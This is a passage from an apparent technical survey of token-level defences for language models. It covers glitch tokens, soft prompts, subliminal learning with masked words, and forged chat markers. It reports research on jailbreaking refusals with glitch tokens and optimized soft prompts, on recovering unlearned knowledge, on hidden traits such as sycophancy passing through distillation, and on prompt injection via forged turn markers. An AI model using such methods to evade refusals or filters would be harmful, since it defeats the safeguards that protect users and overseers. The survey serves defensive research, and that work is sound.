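Someone who types "fortawesome" also has no reason to bypass the table, but an attacker might. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them, and GlitchPatch reduced that to 6.1%. But an attacker could test tokens in advance and use only those that the system doesn't repair. In Qwen3.8-27B, 3,681 glitch tokens remain. A service could delete these from its inputs, but 1,473 of them are bytes or other short units with no alternative split, and some may be needed to write rare characters.

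## Soft prompts: inputs that match no token

An exact list can work against glitch tokens because each one has its own identifier, but it doesn't work against a soft prompt, which consists of vectors found by optimization and fed directly to the model. These vectors have no identifiers and bypass both the tokenizer and the embedding table, so a filter that checks text or identifiers against a list has nothing to check.

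### Training the input instead of the model

Developers often adapt a model to a task by changing its weights. In prompt tuning, they keep the weights fixed and train only a few input vectors, which they place next to the embeddings of the user's text. To make a model label film reviews as positive or negative, for example, they might start with random vectors or with the embeddings of ordinary words. A program runs the model on a labelled review, measures the error, and calculates how a small change to each number in the vectors would reduce it. It applies these changes and repeats the process with more reviews. The goal is the prompt with the smallest average error:

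$$p^*=\arg\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{loss}\big(M(p+x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $M$ is the fixed model, $x_i$ is a review, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $p+x_i$ stands for the soft prompt joined to the review's embeddings.

A soft prompt can be very small. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) used soft prompts to adapt Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, to find objects in 20 specialised image collections, such as aerial photographs. Each soft prompt had one to three vectors, or 7,168 numbers on average. They raised the model's average score from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100. LoRA, a common method that trains additional weights, also reached 14.2 at its best setting but needed 174.6 million numbers.

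One vector can also carry far more information than one token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 entries carries about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, in theory enough for about 3,860 tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this capacity a model can use by training a separate vector for each text until the fixed model could predict the text from it. Given one vector and the correct preceding tokens, Llama-3.1-8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly in passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For random words, which the model can't guess from context, the maximum was 792 tokens. No entry in the vocabulary has a similar effect, so a soft vector isn't equivalent to a token.

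### What the nearest tokens reveal

A filter could try to turn a soft prompt back into text by replacing each vector with its nearest token, a method called nearest-token projection. The result often has nothing to do with the task. When *CoSPED* (2025) applied this method to a prompt of 100 vectors, the nearest tokens were entries 0 to 99 of the vocabulary. In *Your Model Already Knows*, training started from the embedding of a space, and the nearest text tokens afterwards were still close to that embedding, so they reflected the starting point rather than what the prompt did.

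In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) asked whether someone could choose the misleading text in advance. They hypothesized that for any task and any text, some soft prompt performs the task almost as well as the best one of the same length, while its nearest tokens spell out the text. The text can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it.

They tested this on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with five classification tasks. For each task, they used 62 target texts. Of these, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. Each search started from the embeddings of the target text and minimised the sum of two terms:

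$$\text{task error}\;+\;\gamma\,\frac{|p-e|^2}{L}$$

The second term penalises distance between the soft prompt $p$ and the target text's embeddings $e$, and $L$ is the number of vectors. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of 0.01 worked well for every task. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting points without the penalty. They ran everything three times and averaged the results:

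| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy near irrelevant text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

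An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. In one case, the nearest tokens exactly spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but the prompt made the model sort news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. In another, they spelled out a line of program code, but the prompt made the model grade film reviews.

Keeping soft prompts close to a description of the task didn't improve accuracy either. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts to stay close to them. On average, these prompts were 1.6% less accurate than unconstrained ones, compared with 1.4% for prompts kept close to irrelevant text.

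With a prompt of only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete, with little loss of accuracy. The loss was also smaller in larger models. On the two-grade film reviews, it fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors project to the same token. The model computes with the vectors' exact values, however, and its many layers can turn small differences between them into very different behaviour.

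Their projection chose the token with the highest dot product, which favours long vectors, so it doesn't always pick the nearest token. With the vectors from the earlier example, it would assign the forbidden token's vector f to the token m, because m points the same way and is five times as long. Khashabi and colleagues also prove that infinitely many vectors project to each token under any ordinary distance measure, so changing the measure doesn't make the projection unique.

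### Two consequences for filters

A filter that relies on nearest tokens can miss a harmful soft prompt. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows customers the nearest tokens, which describe a fair ranking, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group. Customers who test it on a few applications might not notice.

The same result weakens the argument that vectors near a forbidden token can replace it. If a vector next to an irrelevant instruction can sort news articles, a vector next to a forbidden token can have a different effect from the token itself. Blocking every vector near the token would stop some harmless inputs and still miss harmful ones elsewhere.

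But these prompts came from a search for unusual vectors. A small random change to a token's vector may have almost no effect, as in the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found inside larger models. Prompt Waywardness shows that optimization can find exceptions close to ordinary text. It doesn't show that a typical nearby vector behaves this way, and it didn't test whether real tokens can substitute for one another.

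### Better descriptions of soft prompts

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes several ways to judge whether a text describes a soft prompt faithfully. One compares their vectors, and others compare the outputs they produce or how well they perform the task. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts have vectors close to those of their texts, but the texts describe something else entirely. A filter's owner mainly cares about a prompt's effect, so comparing outputs or performance is more useful.

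Newer methods use the model itself to describe the soft prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents InSPEcT, which takes the internal states that a soft prompt produces and inserts them into a second run of the model, which then generates a description. InSPEcT often described the task accurately, especially when the soft prompt worked well.

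Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate soft prompts into text. They trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for 539 varied tasks and paired each with written instructions for its task. To test the translator on tasks it had not seen, they gave its translations to the original model as ordinary prompts. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 for word overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The translations scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score, while InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%.

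The low score is only partly due to the translator, since the original written instructions themselves scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples can learn details that a short instruction may leave out, such as the exact form of the expected answers. Even a good description of the task may therefore miss much of what the vectors do.

Some translations were also plainly wrong. For example, the translator described a soft prompt for grading film reviews as one for identifying invitations and retweets. In the main test, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten descriptions per task and kept the one that worked best on training examples. A filter that receives an unknown soft prompt couldn't choose this way because it has no such examples. It would also need a translator for each model, and someone could build a soft prompt to mislead it.

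### Refusals and forgotten knowledge

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) showed in *Soft Prompt Threats* that optimized vectors could make four open models comply with requests they should refuse, using less computation than retraining the models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* that this works even when the altered vectors still project to the exact text of the original request.

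Schwinn and colleagues also tested unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They used a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and asked it 55 questions about the books. The original model answered 34.5% correctly, and the unlearned one 3.6%. Soft prompts raised the unlearned model's score to as much as 30.9%.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the soft prompts restored nearly all the lost knowledge. The original model had one attempt at each question. The soft-prompt score counted a question as answered if the correct answer appeared in any of several outputs, including some that the researchers decoded from the model's intermediate layers. When they sampled 100 varied answers per question without a soft prompt, the unlearned model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once.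 Repeated attempts alone could therefore recover much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

A soft prompt can also supply the information it appears to recover. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, optimized vectors to make models produce specific answers about fictional authors. For Llama 2, this took an average of 3.07 vectors if the model had never been trained on the material, 2.95 if it had, and 3.06 to 3.40 after various unlearning methods were applied. The differences were not statistically significant, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that had unlearned the answers from one that was never trained on them.

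They then made the model produce random strings, which it had almost certainly never seen. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. These results, like those of Kuratov and colleagues, suggest that a vector can carry the text itself. So an auditor who optimizes a soft prompt to produce a particular sentence can't conclude that the model remembered it.

This objection applies less to the Harry Potter test. Schwinn and colleagues optimized their vectors to produce an agreeable opening that didn't contain the answer, so the model still had to supply it. An audit that hides the answer from the optimizer gives better evidence of remaining knowledge, but it should also allow the same number of attempts with and without the soft prompt.

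Similarly, breaking the connection between a name and a concept in an image generator can leave other inputs that still produce the concept. Developers try to erase concepts such as copyrighted characters from these models, often by targeting a keyword. *LURE* (2026) reports that erased concepts can often be restored, typically by optimizing text embeddings without changing the weights. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) found that concepts were harder to recover when the erasure covered more than one keyword.

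### Why a soft prompt rarely works on another model

A soft prompt can't be typed as text, so an attacker who optimizes one on an open model still needs a way to feed it to the target. Images are a partial exception, because a model that accepts them converts them into vectors that need not match any token. However, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which images optimized to bypass one model's refusals did not work on others.

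Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with soft prompts. They grouped eight language models by vector length (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers) so that a prompt from one model would fit the others in its group. They optimized prompts to bypass refusals on one model and then tried them on the others in the group, where they mostly failed to increase harmful output. Text attacks can carry over more easily because different models learn to respond to the same text in similar ways, even if they represent it with different numbers.

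They explain the difference with a simplified model that has one output, $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the internal vector for input $x$, and $w$ is a set of output weights. A second model uses the same vectors but rotates them by a matrix $Q^{-1}$, and it rotates its output weights to match. The rotations cancel, so the two models give the same output for every ordinary input:

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

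Suppose an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vector. The output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ in the first model but by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$ in the second, because nothing has rotated $\delta$ to fit the second model.

In two dimensions, let both $w$ and $\delta$ be (1, 0). Adding $\delta$ raises the first model's output by 1. If the second model's vectors are rotated 90 degrees from the first's, its output depends only on the second coordinate, so adding $\delta$ has no effect. If they are rotated 180 degrees, adding $\delta$ lowers its output by 1.

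For a given length, the most effective $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The share of its effect that carries over is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated version $Qw$:

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{|w|^2}=\cos\theta$$

If the rotation is random, $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average is zero. With $H$ dimensions, its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately:

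$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\times 4096}}\approx 0.012$$

At 4,096 dimensions, the second model's output therefore changes only about 1.2% as much as the first model's, and half the time it changes in the wrong direction. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the probability that at least 10% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

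Rotation leaves distances and angles between vectors unchanged. The same tokens can therefore be neighbours in two models, as Lee and colleagues found within some model families, even if a soft prompt from one model is useless in the other. Someone who learns from an open model that two tokens are close might be able to use that in another model, since both tokens exist as text, but the coordinates of an unusual point between them don't carry over in the same way.

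Real models differ by more than a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so 0.012 isn't a prediction for any particular pair. Their soft-prompt searches were also unstable, and results varied between runs even on the model they were attacking.

Soft prompts did carry over between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, giving 13 models including the original. Prompts optimized on one version often worked just as well on another. The average cosine similarity between the versions' internal states was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A soft prompt made for an open model could therefore also work on a company's fine-tuned copy, if an attacker could supply vectors to that copy.

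Soft prompts can also transfer only partially to another model. In *Your Model Already Knows*, soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B raised that model's score by 3.9 points and, without retraining, raised the newer Qwen3.5-9B's score by 0.8 points. *Don't Start Over* (2026) instead trains an adapter to convert users' personalised soft prompts when a service changes models.

### Changing the vectors to make answers safer

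A service that runs its own model can also use its access to the input vectors for protection. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the vectors of a user's request, but not its text or token identifiers, until the model gives a safer answer.

Their system generates an answer and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it for 13 kinds of harm. If the highest score is at least 0.1, the system adds small random changes to the request's vectors, generates an answer for each version, and compares the scores. It uses them to estimate which direction would reduce the harm, then moves the vectors a small step that way. It repeats this up to ten times, keeping the vectors' cosine similarity to the originals above a set minimum.

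Saglam and Kalogerias tested this on 2,000 harmful requests written to get past safety training. The table shows how many led to answers that the moderation service flagged.

| Model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 126 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 |

In every case, the original tokens were still the nearest ones to the changed vectors. The changes altered the answer but were too small to alter the projected text, as in Prompt Waywardness.

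The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same moderation service guided the search and measured its success. The system keeps changing the vectors until the score falls below 0.1, so it may find harmful answers that the service misses. A separate judge would be a stronger test. A provider could also use the moderation service to withhold flagged answers, which would take much less computing, but changing the vectors may still give the user a useful answer.

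For requests that needed adjusting, the search took an average of 8 to 29 seconds, depending on the model and the type of request. The average over all requests was much lower because many needed no adjustment. With Llama 3.1-8B, only 218 of the 2,000 harmful requests needed adjusting. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the weaker results for Gemma to its smaller vectors or weaker safety training.

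## Removing a word from training labels while its neighbours remain

Developers can also filter a model's training data. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to favour a brand could remove the brand's name from that data instead of from users' messages. Experiments on this kind of filtering directly test the argument about neighbours, because researchers can remove one token, then its neighbours, and measure what the model still learns. These experiments concern training data and a model's output vectors, so they don't show what happens when a service deletes a word from a live prompt.

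### Training one model on another

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used techniques in language model development, because it can compress a large model into a smaller one or pass abilities from one generation to the next. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. In hard distillation, it learns only from text that the teacher wrote.

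Subliminal learning happens when a student model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. In the standard experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. After training on these lists, the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

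The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when only the smallest possible LoRA adapter was trained.

A blocklist has nothing to remove from a list of numbers. It is more relevant when the teacher favours a word and the developer removes that word from the student's training labels.

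### Why output vectors overlap

At its output, a model scores each token by multiplying the final internal state by that token's row in the unembedding. If training moves the state by $\Delta h$, the score of token $i$ changes by:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{score}_i = W_i\cdot\Delta h$$

Here $W_i$ is the token's output vector. If all output vectors were perpendicular, training could raise one token's score without changing the others. But OpenAI's gpt-oss models have 201,088 tokens in a space of 2,880 dimensions, which has room for only 2,880 mutually perpendicular vectors, so some tokens must share directions. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck.

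Suppose a developer masks a word whose output vector is (1.0, 0.2), but training still moves the state by (0.9, 0.3), which raises the score of the word's neighbour.

| Token | Output vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked word | (1.0, 0.2) | +0.96 |
| Neighbour | (0.9, 0.3) | +0.90 |
| Unrelated word | (−0.3, 0.9) | 0 |

The masked word's score rises even more than the neighbour's, although training never rewarded it.

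The shortage of room makes some overlap unavoidable but doesn't determine which tokens overlap most. Those tend to be related words. In one model, the tokens that rose along with "seven" were other number words, and those that rose with "owl" included "eagle" and differently capitalised versions of "owl".

### A masked brand name becomes more likely

Those examples come from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, in which Madl (2026) tested whether a student learns to favour a word left out of its training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

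Madl fine-tuned a teacher to give one token a high probability, stopping early so that the teacher could still write fluently. The student started as a copy of the original model and learned to match the teacher's probabilities after random sequences of tokens. The loss excluded the chosen token in both models, so the student got no direct signal to produce it. Madl measured leakage as the probability the student gave that token on neutral prompts it had not trained on.

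Before training, it was about 0.00007. Afterwards it averaged 0.51 in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 0.62 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Repeated runs ranged from 0.49 to 0.57 for Pythia and from 0.56 to 0.74 for Qwen.

Brand names leaked too. In Pythia, across ten brands with five runs each, the masked name reached an average probability of 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting level, with individual brands ranging from 0.09 to 0.75. When the students wrote freely after 28 neutral prompts, they named the brand every time, while the original model never did.

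Calling this a preference may be an overstatement. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by teachers prompted to love or hate cats. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Sentiment did carry over for some other traits, such as the colour crimson. Madl's main measure is also only how likely a word is, so a company that masks a rival's name could end up with a chatbot that mentions the rival often without praising it.

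### How far the blocklist has to grow

Madl then also masked the word's nearest neighbours, starting with those whose output vectors were most similar to the word's own. For comparison, he masked equal numbers of random tokens that were about as common.

| Masked in addition to the word | Leakage with neighbours masked | Leakage with random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 tokens | 0.33 | 0.49 |
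| 20 tokens | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100 tokens | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Masking random tokens made no difference, so the effect depends on which tokens the developer masks. The reduction per token shrinks as the list grows. The first five neighbours lower the leakage by an average of 0.032 each, the next 15 by 0.008 each, and the last 80 by about 0.002 each. Removing 94% of the leakage takes a blocklist of 101 entries, the word itself plus 100 neighbours, and the remaining 0.03 is still more than 400 times the word's original probability. These figures come from a single run in Pythia-410M, so another word might need a much shorter or longer list.

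Protecting 100 unrelated words this way would take about 10,000 entries, a fifth of Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. The student would then learn nothing directly from the teacher about when to use those 10,000 tokens. The list for a brand such as Nissan could easily include its competitors.

Madl also tried a real blocklist of 403 terms, which gave 55 single tokens to mask. He chose five offensive tokens from the list and trained a teacher to favour each. All five leaked, at 1,000 to 100,000 times their original probability. He had deliberately picked tokens with few neighbours on the list (one to five of the nearest 40), so the test shows that such a filter can fail but not how often it would.

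### Removing the overlap instead

If the overlap between output vectors causes the leakage, removing it should stop the leakage even when the neighbours stay in the training data. Madl did this by making the masked word's output vector orthogonal, or perpendicular, to those of its neighbours. With a single neighbour $n$, the new vector for the word $f$ is:

$$f' = f-\frac{f\cdot n}{|n|^2}\,n$$

For the vectors in the example, this gives (1.0, 0.2) − 1.07 × (0.9, 0.3) = (0.04, −0.12). Training on the neighbour no longer changes the word's score.

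In Pythia-410M, this edit cut the leakage from about 0.5 to below 0.001. Making the vector perpendicular to the same number of random directions had no effect. The edit left the model's predictions on neutral text unchanged, and the student could still learn the word when Madl included it in the loss. He got the same result with eight different words and, for one word, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

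The example also shows a weakness of this test. The edited vector is only about an eighth as long as the original, so the word might rank below other tokens only because its scores have become small. Madl acknowledges this and ran a further experiment that left the word's vector unchanged.

This time the student learned without a specially trained teacher, by matching the original model's own probabilities with some extra probability added to the masked word's neighbours. Adding 0.2 in total raised the masked word's probability to 0.07, and adding 0.4 raised it to 0.13. Adding the same amounts to random tokens left it at 0.0002 or less. Results in three model families were similar, between 0.06 and 0.16.

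Extra probability on the neighbours is therefore enough to install the preference, but the effect is well under half as strong as the original. The rest of the effect may come from the exact pattern of the teacher's scores. When Madl gave the student the teacher's scores for the neighbours and the original model's scores for everything else, leakage reached 0.44, close to the full 0.49.

### A different student does not help

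Cloud and colleagues found that ordinary subliminal learning through numbers needs a teacher and student that start from the same model. Masked words still leaked when Madl trained RedPajama-3B on the outputs of a Pythia teacher, so choosing a different student didn't avoid the problem. The two models share a tokenizer, but different developers trained them on different data. The leakage averaged 0.58 over twelve words, compared with 0.53 for a student that started from the same model as the teacher.

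This is probably because separately trained models learn similar neighbourhoods. In Pythia-410M and a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the data, a token's 40 nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.66 (shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list), or about 32 shared neighbours out of 40.

Keeping only the teacher's top choice at each step, instead of its full probabilities, didn't help much either. It lowered the average leakage over six words from 0.55 to 0.51.

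Checking the finished student worked better than checking its training labels. Masking excludes a word from the loss, but the trained student gives that word an unusually high probability, which anyone can measure. Madl compared students with others trained without a favoured word and looked for the tokens whose probability had risen most. In a test of 60 students, the masked word was among the top five tokens 80% of the time, and all the misses involved the same word. A developer who finds the word this way can edit its output vector.

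### Weaker effects in realistic conditions

The main experiments used random token sequences, which are unusual training data, and they overstate the effect a developer should expect from ordinary text. When Madl trained the student on natural text with the word deleted, the word's probability rose by 0.15 more than in a control, compared with 0.49 for random sequences. An increase of 0.15 is still large for a word that the student never saw.

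The results also apply mostly to words that are single tokens. When a name took several tokens and Madl masked all of them, only the first token became more likely, and the student didn't get better at completing the name. Many company and personal names take several tokens, so masking may work better on them. Preferences for a whole group of brands did transfer, and masking the group's members and their neighbours reduced the effect without removing it.

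Storing the student's weights in a 16-bit format throughout training cut the leakage from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen, apparently because rounding erased the small changes that carry the effect. But the leakage remained intact in the mixed setup that many developers use, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

### Behaviours that have no single word

Some traits don't depend on any particular word. Madl trained a teacher based on Gemma-3-1B to be sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. He then trained a student on its outputs but masked words that signal agreement or correction, such as "yes" and "wrong".

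When only the words themselves were masked in the training labels, the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. Masking their neighbours as well lowered this only to 59%, although the same step had nearly eliminated the leakage of a single word. Masking up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted agreement, along with their neighbours, didn't remove the behaviour either.

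To locate the behaviour, Madl swapped parts between the student and the original model. The student's inner layers kept the full behaviour when combined with the original output table, while the student's output table carried almost none of it on its own. The test used only about 20 facts, and the training prompts still contained factual claims, so the student was exposed to the situations in which the teacher agreed. Even so, a longer blocklist is unlikely to stop a behaviour that the inner layers compute from the whole prompt.

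Skills can pass to a student in a similar way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters by training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for such traits without knowing what they are. They have one teacher produce datasets for several tasks and train a separate copy of the student on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes each task requires should vary, so their method looks for the most consistent change. It found animal preferences that had passed through seven tasks, but they didn't test it on sycophancy. The method also returns a change even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to amplify that change in the model and judge whether it represents a trait.

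### The dispute over owls and numbers

Madl's explanation builds on token entanglement, a hypothesis Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025). Under this hypothesis, raising the probability of one token also raises that of certain unrelated tokens, because their output vectors share directions. If so, a prompt about loving owls would make a number such as 087 slightly more common in the teacher's lists. Training the student on those lists would raise the probability of 087, and therefore of "owl" too.

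The researchers found that entangled numbers were more frequent in the training lists for most animals. Prompting also worked without any training. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability of it naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. But when they kept unlikely tokens out of the teacher's lists, which should have removed most of the entangled numbers, the success rate for owls fell only from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that some entangled tokens may be more likely than expected, or that there may be more than one mechanism.

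Schrodi and colleagues offered a rival explanation based on divergence tokens, the few positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Masking those positions removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that, on average, just five tokens in a sequence carried 67% of the measured signal for an owl preference and 71% for malicious responses.

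Both explanations can be partly right. Madl repeated his test with number sequences, using a favourite digit as the masked token. The digit's probability rose to only 0.017, about 110 times its starting level, and editing its output vector removed the increase. Overlapping output vectors therefore play some part in that setting, but Madl doesn't claim they are the main cause.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer through numbers disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, and often when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues confirmed that LoRA makes the effect much stronger, but also produced it without LoRA by using far more data. LoRA doesn't explain Madl's main results, because he trained all his students' weights.

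Other evidence suggests that similar output vectors aren't enough to link an animal and a number. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) compared the chat and base versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Prompts about loving a number made 18 of 20 animals more likely in the chat version but only one in the base version, although the two versions had nearly identical output vectors. Chauhan and Shah point out that the base version may not treat "you love" as an instruction. In an informal one-night experiment, *was it owl a dream* found that the scores of supposedly entangled numbers stayed flat across a model's layers while the animal's score rose, but its author calls the result inconclusive.

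### Weaker predictions in a larger model

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether the link between animals and numbers holds in larger models. It compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. For each animal-number pair, it measured the cosine similarity of the output vectors and how likely the model was to name the animal after a prompt about loving the number.

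The average correlation between the two was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one, and it fell for 14 of the 18 animals. Even a correlation of 0.188 is weak, accounting for less than 4% of the variation.

He also copied the internal state at the answer position from one number prompt into another. Halfway through the smaller model, this barely changed the answer, but at the same point in the larger model, the answer mostly followed the copied state. The larger model had already done much of the computation that determined its answer by then, and comparing fixed output vectors can't capture that computation.

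Velmurugan only prompted finished models, so his results don't show what a student would learn in training. He also compared his measures with another group's training results for 16 animals. Similarity between output vectors correlated at 0.56 with how strongly students picked up each animal, but this fell just short of his threshold after correction for multiple tests.

In Madl's experiments, leakage rose from 0.02 in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.51 at 410 million and 0.65 at 1.4 billion, then dipped to 0.57 at 6.9 billion. This doesn't contradict Velmurugan's result, because the two studies looked at different kinds of neighbours. Madl masked the tokens with the most similar output vectors, which are often closely related words, while Velmurugan compared animals with numbers, which have no obvious connection. Madl's largest model is also a tenth the size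 of Velmurugan's, so the list of 101 entries may not be a good guide to what a 70-billion-parameter student would need.

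## Forged chat markers: appearance against identifier

Blocking forged chat markers takes a much shorter list than masking a brand name and its hundred neighbours. The five models that Yang and colleagues tested in *Nameless Tokenization* have chat templates with 4 to 13 control tokens each.

People forge these markers mainly for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source. Suppose a web page contains typed copies of the markers that end one turn and start the user's next one, followed by a request. If a model summarising the page accepts the copies as real markers, the request seems to come from the user.

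A forged marker can work in two ways. The tokenizer may convert it into the reserved identifier, so the model receives the same token as at a real boundary. Or the tokenizer may encode it as ordinary tokens, and the model may still treat it as a boundary because it looks like one.

### How typed text becomes a control token

Chat software usually pastes all the messages into the template and then tokenizes the finished string. That string doesn't show which characters came from the template and which came from a user or a web page, so the tokenizer converts markers from both.

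Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents a setting, `split_special_tokens`, that changes this. When it is on, the tokenizer breaks a special token's string into ordinary tokens, like any other text. It is off by default. Turning it on for the finished string would also break up the template's own markers, so a service has to encode messages separately from the template.

In *Token Injection*, Ding, Xu and colleagues report that control-token strings in ordinary messages could crash several widely used programs for running models. They estimate that almost no open models have the setting turned on.

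When Willison described the setting in 2024, he suggested that the library's function for filling in chat templates might work better, but he wanted confirmation that it handled such strings correctly. Yang and colleagues later audited the function and found that a marker in a user's message still became a reserved identifier with 99.6% of the models they checked.

### StruQ and the ordinary look-alike

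*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used reserved tokens to separate a developer's instructions from the data a model should process. Many applications at the time relied on plain-text labels. The Alpaca format, for example, marks the instruction with hash marks, the word "instruction" and a colon, and uses similar labels for the data and the response. Anyone who supplied data could type the same labels. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, an injected instruction succeeded 6% of the time on its own, but 96% of the time when it followed a fake response and used labels in the correct format.

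StruQ replaced the labels with five reserved tokens, one each for the hash marks, the colon and the three words. Fine-tuning wasn't enough to learn useful vectors for these new tokens from scratch, so each one started with the vector of the ordinary token it replaced, and fine-tuning then adjusted that vector.

A filter deleted the reserved tokens' strings from the data. It repeated this until nothing changed, because deleting one match can create another. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

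The filter also had to delete double hash marks, which weren't reserved, because Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could use them in place of the reserved token with some success. One likely reason is that the reserved token's vector started as a copy of the one for ordinary hash marks and may have stayed close to it, but they didn't test this.

StruQ also trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. Some training examples had a second instruction in the data, and the correct response answered only the first. Before this training, slightly altered labels worked 85% to 93% of the time on Llama and Mistral models. Labels whose words had been swapped for others with nearby vectors worked 61% of the time on Llama and 73% on Mistral. With StruQ, none of these imitations worked more than 1% of the time.

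The reserved tokens may have contributed little to this result. When Chen and colleagues kept the plain-text labels but used the same training and filter, the most successful forged label they tested still worked only 1% of the time. The main measured benefit of the five reserved tokens was an increase in the answer-quality score from 66.0% to 67.6%.

StruQ's original tests mostly used a single injected phrase, and an automated search for effective attack text still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that using ordinary tokens with vectors close to those of the filtered tokens made an optimized attack on StruQ more successful, but had little consistent effect on hand-written attacks.

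### What the special-token setting misses

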